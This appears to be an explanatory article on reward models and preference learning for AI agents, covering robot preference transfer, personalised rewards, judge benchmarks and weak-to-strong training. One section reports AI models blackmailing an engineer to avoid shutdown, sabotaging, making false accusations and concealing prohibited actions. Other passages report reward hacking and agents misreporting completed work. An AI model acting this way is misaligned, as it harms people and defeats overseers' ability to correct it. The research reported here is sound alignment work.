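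| Reasons and principles | The model applies them outside the examples that taught them |

### Matching new robot behaviour to old choices

Much of the direct evidence comes from robots, because a simulator can measure how well a robot does a task that nobody has rated. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot on such a task by reusing choices that people made on related ones. The researchers collected 100 human comparisons for each related task, such as opening a door or closing a window. In each, a person chose between two short recordings of the robot's movements.

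A neural network called an encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, in the same form for every task. Small adapters handle the differences between robots' sensors and joints. The method then subtracts one recording's list from the other's to describe how they differ, and a second network compresses the result. The compressed version must keep enough information to reconstruct the difference and predict the person's choice. It must also have similar statistics for every source task, which makes the network less likely to store which task a recording came from.

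When the robot starts the new task, the method pairs up recordings of its attempts and matches each pair with labelled pairs from the source tasks. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. Two pairs match well if each has a similar position relative to the other pairs in its own set. The new pair's label comes from a vote among its matches, in which stronger matches count for more. The reward model then trains on these automatic labels, each with the weight

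(share of the vote for the winning label) × exp(−reconstruction error / average error on the source tasks)

Suppose 80% of the vote favours recording A. If the reconstruction error is average, the label gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.37, or 0.29. An error three times the average means the pair is unlike anything in the source tasks, and the weight falls to 0.04. The robot also starts with a usable reward model from the source tasks.

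Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks. Seven involved a robot arm, and in the eighth a two-legged figure learned to walk from comparisons of standing and running. The method consistently beat earlier ways of transferring preferences, and it matched or exceeded training on new labels that a program computed from the true reward. When the source tasks used a different robot, success fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a physical arm, the trained policies stacked cubes in seven of ten attempts and moved an object into a container in six of ten. PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw movements, succeeded in two of ten attempts at stacking and one of ten at the container task.

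In two of the matches, the basis for choosing between recordings carried over from one task to another. One pair of recordings of sweeping an object most strongly matched a pair from the window-closing task, because both choices depended on how efficiently the arm approached its target. Another sweeping pair matched a door-opening pair, because both choices depended on whether the arm engaged the object at all.

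The method assumes that tasks share these qualities, as most arm tasks do. Wang and colleagues leave open how to transfer preferences about a quality missing from every source task. In their experiments, the safeguards against unfamiliar pairs made little difference for closing a drawer but more for stacking cubes, which requires precise placement that the source tasks lacked. Comparisons of booking pages might likewise teach an agent to avoid unnecessary steps in the spreadsheet job, but they would not teach it how to treat incomplete records. The accuracy figures also come from a program that knows the true reward, so they measure success at the task rather than agreement with people's tastes.

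### One reward model for many robots

PrefO2O needs a suitable set of source tasks for each new task. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a single reward model, also called Robometer, for robot manipulation in general. The model receives a written instruction and a video, and after each frame it estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. It builds on a 4-billion-parameter model already trained on images and text. Its own training set contains more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people.

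Progress is easy to label in a successful demonstration, since the frame halfway through can count as 50% complete. It is harder to label in a failed attempt, where a robot might carry a marker to a pen holder and then drop it, losing the progress it had made. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to choose which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better. They needed no human raters for these comparisons because they built pairs with known answers, setting a success beside a failure, a video of the right task beside one of another task, or a normal video beside one that runs partly backwards.

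They tested the model on 976 recordings from three institutions. The recordings covered six types of body, counting human hands as one, and three of the six were absent from training. The scores in the table measure how well the model ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. A perfect order scores 1, and an order unrelated to quality scores about 0.

| Training signal | Ranking score |
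|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.54 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 |

The best rival model scored 0.50. When the researchers replaced the pretrained model with a smaller network, the score fell to 0.01. Transfer therefore depended heavily on what the model had learned from images and text before training on robot data.

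Robometer's rewards also worked for training. Within 45 minutes of practice with them, a robot arm improved from 20% to 85% success on a task. With the rival's rewards it reached only 55%, partly because those rewards were often at the maximum when the arm picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, Robometer's rewards raised success from 20% to 70%, while the rival's brought no improvement.

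Robometer's score for detecting failures averaged 0.81 over seven tasks but was only 0.58 for folding a towel, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. It works from a sample of frames, so it can miss an important event early in a long job, and it cannot detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips. The comparisons also train it mainly to separate completed work from incomplete work, so they offer little help in choosing between two spreadsheet rescues that both load every row, which is where the barber's preferences matter most.

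### Inferring what a demonstration was for

Similarity between tasks depends on what the person was trying to achieve. Suppose someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The next day, the table holds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The person would want the robot to pack the clay, because it is also an art supply, even though the scrubber looks most like a paintbrush and the toothbrush has the most similar name.

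*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to find the relevant similarity. The language model compares a person's demonstrations with ordinary robot movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path to the goal. It then describes the intent that explains the difference, for example "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, such as clay, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. If the object is relevant, the method treats it as the corresponding object from training, so clay is scored as if it were a paintbrush. Otherwise, the method treats it as a distraction. The method changes only the input to the learned reward function.

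The tests covered four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects: carrying a mug, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing items in a drawer. Amin and colleagues simulated human preferences and measured how often the method predicted which of two robot movements a person would prefer. It beat the next-best method by 7% on the first two tasks and by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks, where the same objects could serve different purposes. A version that used the same language model without inferring an intent often missed relevant objects. The method also picked out the clay when it was run on a physical robot.

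The transfer goes wrong if the language model describes the intent too narrowly or too broadly. When the barber removes user accounts because people will give up, "avoid accounts" is too narrow because it still allows a page that makes customers install an app. "Collect as little information as possible" is too broad because the agent might then drop phone numbers from the rescued records.

Amin and colleagues prove that the error in the reward is limited when the new situation is similar enough to the old one. But their measure of similarity uses the inferred intent, so the guarantee gives little protection when that intent is wrong. Their method also does not abstain when the language model is uncertain. They suggest asking the user more questions, which a coding agent could easily do by showing the barber its one-sentence description of the intent before starting work.

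### Weighting shared features for one person

Even when an agent understands the purpose of a task, two people may want different results. A dentist who asks for a booking page may care more than the barber about complete patient details and less about a quick form. A reward model trained on both people's comparisons, without labels showing who made them, will learn an average that suits neither.

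Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, separate what people notice from how much they care about it. The reward for person h is

r(h, x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Each φ is a feature of reply y to prompt x, and the features are the same for everyone. Each person has their own weights w, which can be negative. The following example uses two features, booking speed and the amount of detail collected.

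| | Speed | Detail | Barber's score (weights 3 and 1) | Dentist's score (weights 1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Page A** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| **Page B** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the barber prefers page A with probability σ(0.9), or 71%, and the dentist prefers it with probability σ(−1.3), or 21%. The average is 46%, so a reward model that ignores who is choosing would rate the pages almost equally. If both people must get the same page, page B is the better choice and matches their preferences 54% of the time on average. Giving each person the page with the higher personal score raises the average match rate to 75%.

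The reward model learns the features during training from many people's comparisons, so nobody has to name them. It also learns a set of weights for each person. The only extra information it needs is an anonymous label showing who made each choice. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights are fitted, using logistic regression, a simple statistical method that can work with only a few comparisons.

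Barreto and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter language model and 120 simulated raters, whose choices depended on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. When groups of raters had opposite tastes, an ordinary reward model predicted new users' choices no better than chance, while the personalised model still learned useful features. In another test, each model picked the best of up to 40 replies. After 30 comparisons from one simulated user, the personalised model's pick suited that user better than the ordinary model's 66% of the time, ignoring ties.

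These simulated raters chose according to weighted sums of features, so the tests had the method's main assumption built in. A fairer test used eight published reward models as raters, without assuming how they chose, and each in turn served as the new user. With enough examples, the personalised model matched or beat the ordinary one, although the researchers kept only cases where at least three of the eight raters disagreed with the majority.

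All these experiments carry preferences to new people, not to new kinds of task. Using the barber's weights for the spreadsheet job also assumes that the barber cares about the same things there, which could easily be false. The barber wants a booking form to collect very little, because customers are impatient, but may want the shop's own records to keep every detail. Weights learned from booking pages would then lead the agent to discard the information the barber wants to save. A few comparisons of short spreadsheet samples could correct the weights, as long as the features distinguish the samples.

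### Helping the person who judges

The methods so far are meant to avoid the need for human judgements of the new task. Another approach is to make those judgements easier. The barber cannot check ten years of imported appointments unaided, but could with a tool that finds the rows most likely to be wrong.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in their 2018 paper, builds such help in stages:

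1. People train a first set of agents on small tasks they can judge unaided. For example, an agent might compare one spreadsheet row with the corresponding new record.
2. These agents help people judge a larger task. The barber receives a list of mismatched rows, decides which of two imports is better, and trains a second agent with that judgement.
3. The second agent helps people judge something harder still, such as a system that manages all the shop's records, and the process repeats.

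At every stage, the agent trains on a reward model fitted to human judgements, and people make those judgements with help from agents trained at the previous stage. Leike and colleagues gave the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing the novel, so people can train the helpers first.

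Like ordinary preference learning, the proposal assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. But finding a subtle security flaw in a program can take more skill than writing the program, and some faults appear only months later. Splitting the evaluation into parts can also hide problems that don't show up in any single part. For example, a novel may be dull to read even if its plot summary and grammar check both look fine.

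Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate from one stage to the next. If each stage preserves 95% of what people would have judged correctly, and later stages never repair the losses, 77% remains after five stages. People could reduce the loss by checking some of the helpers' work directly, but optimisation could increase it. For example, if the first agent tends to overlook appointments with unusual dates, the second can earn a high reward by handling those appointments badly. Chi and colleagues used a computer-use agent, similar to one stage of such a system, to try out websites. It raised a judge's agreement with people by a few percentage points, which is some evidence for a single stage but not for a long chain of them. Researchers can also test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, which the next section covers.

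Scalable interactive oversight, a framework from February 2026, gives people this kind of help before the agent does the work. It breaks a vague software request into small choices that a non-expert can make, then combines the answers into more precise guidance. It also trains on the feedback. For the spreadsheet, the barber might have to decide whether to keep customers who haven't visited for five years, and what should happen when two appointments clash. A barber who knows the shop can answer these questions without knowing anything about databases.

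Unlike a verdict on the finished work, early choices can prevent a mistake, and they give the developer a more specific record than "import A is better". But the barber can only answer the questions the system asks. If it never asks what to do with misspelled names, the barber may not discover the problem until customers have duplicate records. Training on users' feedback could also favour questions that are pleasant to answer over those that matter most, unless someone checks the finished software too. The framework therefore depends on the system being able to divide a request into the right choices, which may be difficult when the task is new to both the system and the user.

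### Teaching the reasons behind a preference

A developer can also try to teach the agent general principles in the hope that it will apply them to any task. Anthropic had a strong reason to try this because, in fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer, to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the problem to the models' alignment data, which was mostly ordinary chat, while the tests required the models to act on their own with tools. They argue that in situations outside the range of that data, the models fell back on what they had learned about AI characters from their original training text, including science fiction.

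The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases that closely resembled the tests, keeping only responses in which the model behaved well. They then generated new responses to such cases, with instructions that made the model more likely to discuss its ethics and values. In a third, quite different dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer without having to act. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and false accusations.

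| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like cases | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour in test-like cases, with better reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same approach with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data had the same effect as 28 times as much test-like data. It also gave better results in a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits, so it mostly made the original tests less informative. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on test-like cases. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained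 on such cases.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried using the preference model from Claude's RLHF training to select the test-like responses. This worked even less well than selecting responses in which the model simply avoided the bad action. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looks like in this setting, as one would expect from a reward model trained mostly on chat.

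Claude produced the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, so ethical dilemmas alone were not enough to reach the lower rate. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the rewriting could have improved the advice in other ways.

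Other training data also improved behavior in situations it did not cover. In one experiment, a mixture of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to chat-based training tasks also helped, even when the tools were useless for the request. A developer with a large chat dataset can easily add such descriptions to make the data look more like an agent's work.

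These results are the best evidence in this section that a preference can carry over from conversation to action, but they concern serious misconduct, which almost everyone would reject. The barber's wishes are much less universal. An agent might work out from a general principle such as "do not invent facts" that it should leave a missing surname blank, but not how many years of old appointments the barber wants to keep. The researchers also trained mainly on written examples of good answers, not on comparisons.

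A later assessment from the same company is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judges that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, now gives more attention to predicting how training will affect their behaviour. It does so partly because, in real cases, Claude and other systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to conceal prohibited actions.

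The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that broad transfer is possible, while Lindsey describes how often it fails in practice. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on test-like cases, and they had to try many datasets to find one that carried over well. The more serious doubt is whether a model's stated reasons reflect what guides its actions. In the advice experiments, the model learned to write good explanations to users with its private reasoning turned off. Lindsey reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning this way, a well-written explanation becomes weaker evidence of what will guide the next action.

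A developer who teaches the barber's agent a principle should therefore test the agent on a task that looks nothing like the training examples. If the examples were all booking pages, the developer can remove some surnames from a copy of the spreadsheet and see whether the agent makes up surnames to fill the gaps.

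## Testing a reward model before training on it

Training a policy is expensive, and a flaw in the reward model may show only near the end, so the developer first runs a cheaper check on pairs of outputs that people have already compared. The check measures how often the reward model gives the preferred output the higher score. This is called held-out accuracy if none of the pairs appeared in the reward model's training data. Ties count as half, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

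The easiest way to get test pairs is to set aside a random tenth of the dataset. These pairs share their users, models and annotators with the training pairs, so a reward model can score well on them by learning patterns specific to that dataset, yet do worse on other data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons. It chose correctly on 79.3% of unseen HelpSteer3 pairs but only 61.0% of pairs from Anthropic Helpful, another dataset about helpful answers. A model of the same size trained on Anthropic Helpful chose correctly on 72.6% of that dataset's test pairs.

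The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the annotators followed different instructions. People preferred the longer answer 59% of the time in Anthropic Helpful, but only 34% of the time in RAIL, a dataset about avoiding harm. A reward model that had only learned to favour longer answers would therefore score above chance on Anthropic Helpful and far below chance on RAIL.

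Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, although one overrated page in a thousand can ruin a policy, as an earlier section showed.

### A harder test

To find out how the reward model will behave on the barber's next request, a developer can make the test harder in six steps.

1. Hold out whole kinds of task. If the training pairs cover booking pages and shop websites, the test could consist entirely of spreadsheet rescues.
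2. Collect outputs from several agents, including stronger ones than those in the training data. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for agents that operate computers, takes its trajectories from many agents because they differ in style and in how they fail. The developer can also sample many outputs per request and have people inspect the few that score highest, since training will make those more common.
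3. Include longer jobs, and report accuracy separately for each range of lengths.
4. Pair outputs of similar length and format, then reword some of them to see whether the scores change.
5. Have at least two people judge each pair. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators agreed on 88.4% of their verdicts about whether a phone agent had succeeded, before they discussed the rest. When people disagree this often, some of a reward model's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.
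6. Train small policies against several candidate reward models, and check whether the ones with better test scores produce better policies.

The test also needs enough pairs. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points with 50 pairs and 1.4 with 1,000.

Public benchmarks cover parts of this procedure. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased messages from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The domains are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties.

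The ties domain is the most relevant to open-ended work. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise, training could push a policy towards answering "red" almost as strongly as towards answering correctly. In mid-2025 the best reward model averaged 84.1% on the whole benchmark but only 66.3% on precise instructions, which make up much of what the barber asks for.

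### Judging agents at work

RewardBench 2 tests single replies, whereas *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites. Six experts labelled the trajectories, recording whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating the same actions.

The main measure was precision, the share of approved runs that had succeeded. None of the 12 language-model judges reached 70%, so more than 30% of the runs an agent would have trained on were failures. The judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, which have since been replaced by stronger ones. Hand-written rules had a precision of 83.8% but identified only 55.9% of the successes. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent had written "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence instead of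 giving only the name.

The judges often accepted the agent's own account. A user asked one agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent stopped after putting the cereal in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Errors like this can change which agent looks better. On one set of tasks, experts found that an agent using GPT-4o succeeded 42% of the time and one using Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 33% of the time, but a GPT-4o judge put them at 50% and 53%. Judges were far worse at spotting side effects. When Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with different views of the page, only about 7% of its side-effect warnings were correct. A developer who wants to protect the barber's appointment list should therefore test for side effects separately.

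*AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on longer work, using 166 hours of recordings of people operating computers. The people followed closely related instructions, so the researchers could create failures by swapping instructions between recordings. A recording of someone moving Tuesday's appointment to Wednesday would become a failed attempt to cancel it, without any clumsy actions that might reveal the failure. Eleven judges saw up to 300 screenshots per task and differed greatly in how well they accepted valid runs and rejected failed ones. Tools for searching the recording helped some models, but open-weight models did worse with them.

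Some of a judge's error comes from how developers read its score. A judge that rates trajectories from 1 to 20 assigns a probability to every rating, but developers usually keep only the most probable one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead average all the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. On pairs of successful and failed trajectories from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5% with the same model. Judging three criteria separately and combining the results raised it to 78.3%.

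### A benchmark for planning and tool use

These agent benchmarks mainly test whether a judge can tell success from failure. A reward model for open-ended work also has to rank attempts by how well the agent planned, used its tools and dealt with errors. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a benchmark for this called Plan-RewardBench. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories in four families:

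- Complex planning (484 pairs) covers requests that take several tool calls, sometimes with constraints that the user changes along the way.
- Error recovery (361 pairs) covers jobs in which a tool fails or returns nothing.
- Tool irrelevance (275 pairs) covers requests that need no tool, or need one the agent doesn't have.
- Safety refusal (51 pairs) covers requests that the agent should decline, often after a long stretch of harmless work.

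Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by a variety of models. For another 8%, the researchers used fixed rules to insert faults, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call. The remaining 22% are near-misses, in which a language model changed a little of the agent's text in a good trajectory to introduce one fault. It left the tool calls and their results unchanged. A near-miss looks as polished as the original, so a judge has to notice, for example, that the summary contradicts what the tool returned.

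Language models also supplied the labels. Each trajectory received three scores from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median. Trajectories whose scores differed widely went to a further review, and the researchers discarded any that remained unclear. They then paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones of similar length, including many pairs only one point apart, and kept a pair only if a direct comparison also favoured the higher-scoring trajectory.

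In the human audit, two people independently judged 291 pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety. People can therefore apply the criteria consistently, but these figures don't show how often people agreed with the language models' labels.

The table gives the range of accuracy for each kind of judge, in per cent.

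| Kind of judge | Overall | Hardest planning pairs | Error recovery | Safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six reward models that output a score** | 52.8–69.2 | 49.1–66.2 | 49.3–75.4 | 49.0–58.5 |
| **Three generative reward models** | 65.0–66.5 | 58.8–62.1 | 62.2–67.2 | 56.6–62.4 |
| **Twelve general language models** | 50.7–70.0 | 36.2–68.8 | 51.6–74.9 | 40.7–84.8 |

Alibaba's Qwen-Plus had the best overall score, 70.0%, less than a point ahead of a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Each overall score has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the ranking at the top is unreliable. Qwen-Plus also produced some of the trajectories, which may have helped it. The differences between task families are much larger. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals, at 84.8%, but scored 45.8% on the hardest planning pairs, which is below chance. A developer should choose a judge by its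 score on the relevant kind of work rather than by its average.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell most for the general language models, probably because they read both trajectories at once, while an ordinary reward model scores them one at a time. But the pattern changes when Wang and colleagues measure length in turns instead of tokens.

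| Turns in the trajectory | Language-model judges | Reward models that output a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Language models therefore handled many turns better than long text. Even in the hardest planning group, trajectories averaged only about 6,500 tokens, so the collapse above 32,000 tokens is probably based on few pairs. It is still a concern for the barber's 40-step job, whose record of files and error messages could easily exceed 32,000 tokens.

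Many of the errors followed patterns. Judges rewarded unnecessary tool calls, apparently treating effort as helpfulness, and gave credit for retrying a failed call without changing anything. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges favoured the agent that completed the original plan. Training against such a judge would teach the barber's agent to finish the user accounts it had started building, even after the barber asked it to drop them.

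### Strong reward models with weak teachers

The tests so far assume that someone can label the pairs correctly. To study what happens when the work is too hard for the person judging it, researchers replace the person with a weak model and train a stronger model on its labels. They hope the stronger model will learn what the labels are meant to reward and outperform the weak model, a result called weak-to-strong generalisation.

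Le and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to other datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each, they trained a small teacher on half the data, had it label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on those labels. They then tested the student on the other datasets of the same kind without further training. The table shows accuracy for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

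| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Strong student | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Strong student with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model trained on the original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

On HelpSteer3, the student beat its teacher, which looks like success. On Anthropic Helpful, it was barely better than guessing.

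Le and colleagues suspect that training pulls the student's internal representations towards features specific to the source dataset, at the expense of broader knowledge from pretraining. Their remedy, representation anchoring, adds a penalty for moving away from that knowledge:

loss = preference loss + λ × (average squared distance from the frozen model's representations)

The frozen model is a copy of the student made before this training. The penalty compares the two models' final-layer activations for each token of the reply, with λ set to 0.0001. Larger values of λ hurt performance because they kept the student from adapting to the preferences. The developer discards the copy after training, so the only overhead is about 14% more training time.

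Anchoring raised the student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by 6.7 points, but this gain was unusually large. Averaged over all transfers, students without anchoring scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained directly on the target dataset, and anchoring reduced the gap to 5.5 points. A strong model trained on the source dataset's original labels still had a gap of 5.2 points. Anchoring therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to weak labels, but it could not teach the student preferences that the source data lacked. In one transfer, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful with Qwen models, the anchored student was less accurate than its teacher, at 56.8% against 59.4%.

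The datasets differ in prompts, style and labelling, so the experiments don't prove that drifting representations cause the failures. Simpler ways to limit training, such as stopping early, gave part of the benefit.

### When the policy is its own reward model

A developer can also use a DPO-trained policy as an implicit reward model, judging outputs by the score the policy implies for each reply. An explicit reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. It differs only in the last step, where an added layer turns the model's internal representation of the reply into a number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain why this small difference changes how the two generalise in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

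Let h be the list of numbers that represents a reply inside the model, and assume that training changes only the last layer. After one update on a pair, the explicit model's score for some new reply changes in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

This product is positive if the new reply's representation aligns more with the chosen reply's representation than with the rejected one's. Language models tend to give sentences with similar meanings similar representations, so when the score for "Your booking is confirmed" rises, the score for "We have saved your appointment" usually rises too.

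The implicit score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. Making "confirmed" more likely after "Your booking is" takes probability away from alternatives such as "saved", so a reply with the same meaning as the chosen one can lose score. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with one-token replies and fixed representations, an implicit reward model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%.

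The researchers tested the prediction with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to prefer four replies expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement, and both ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, which means they almost always preferred disagreement in the new wordings.

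Another possible explanation is that an implicit reward model's task is harder because it must also be able to write good replies. Razin and colleagues tested this with routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, even though it could not produce any valid routes itself.

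In a more realistic experiment, six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on comparisons of chat replies.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did worse on familiar subjects, whether or not the wording was new, but better on unfamiliar ones. Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. After training on mathematics instead, both kinds of model were close to chance on other subjects. The case against implicit reward models is therefore strongest when the task stays the same and the wording changes. A developer who expects new types of task needs to test both kinds of model.

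### From test score to trained policy

Benchmark accuracy predicts results fairly well when a reward model only selects among finished outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed policy generates N replies and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues did this with 113 reward models and 16 replies per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected replies. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar pattern for code and mathematics. Wang and colleagues had judges pick one of four attempts at tool-using tasks. The first attempts scored 48.7, and perfect selection would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus, their most accurate judge, reached 55.1, while a judge with near 50% accuracy reached 49.4.

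The connection between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy's quality is weaker when the policy trains against the reward model. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Those with low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but all those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest scorers did much worse because they came from a different starting model than the policy. They therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a good reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

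Other studies also found that benchmark scores can be poor predictors of training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest produced the best chat model. Susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than the benchmark score, and policies trained with the smallest reward model tended to raise their reward by writing longer replies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, predicted the ranking of trained policies better than two rival benchmarks, but its rank correlation was only 0.37, and only 0.26 for best-of-N selection.

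*R-Align* provides the clearest counterexample. It trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, each with a different generative reward model, and the two reward models had similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving, while the other collapsed on general questions, science, code and instruction-following. The reward model used to train the policy that collapsed, RRM-32B, was also the best of the three generative models on Plan-RewardBench.

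The coverage coefficient C from an earlier section helps explain why selection is safer than training. Picking the best of 16 replies can make any reply at most 16 times as likely as before, which limits C to √16, or 4. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so the policy can produce outputs unlike any in the test. Accuracy also counts harmless and harmful errors equally. Confusing two pages that both lose appointments does little damage, but ranking either above a working page could do a lot. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by its likely effect on training. These usually predict the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak.

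A low score is thus a good reason to reject a reward model, but one that scores well still needs a trial. The developer could train small policies against the two or three best candidates and have people, or a more expensive judge, compare the results as training proceeds. The trial should be long enough to catch exploitation that begins late, as it did with some of the planted biases.

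## Collecting new comparisons while the agent trains

A reward model can pass every test in the previous section and still fail later, because training leads the policy to outputs that no test set contained. Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did with simulated robots. The procedure is a loop:

1. The current policy attempts each task several times. For the barber's request, it might build four booking websites.
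2. The developer chooses which attempts to compare.
3. People, or a model in their place, judge the pairs.
4. The developer refits the reward model on the old and new judgements together.
5. The policy trains against the refitted reward model, and the loop starts again.

### A label schedule from 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this loop to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2. They trained it to continue stories in a cheerful tone or with vivid description, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, so they only had to read each prompt once to compare all four.

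The policy made two million attempts per task, and training paused whenever too few labels had arrived. Before attempt n, the system required

labels(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

where N₀ is the number of labels collected at the start, N is the final number and T is the total number of attempts. Suppose N₀ is 10,000 and N is 60,000. Halfway through, the bracket is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, so training pauses unless 10,000 + 50,000 × 0.75 = 47,500 labels are in. The last quarter of training needs only 3,125 more. The schedule therefore collects most judgements early but saves some for the nearly finished policy.

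The researchers trained the reward model once before the first attempt and 19 more times after that, each after the same number of new labels. Each time, they started from the original language model and trained for one pass over all the labels collected so far.

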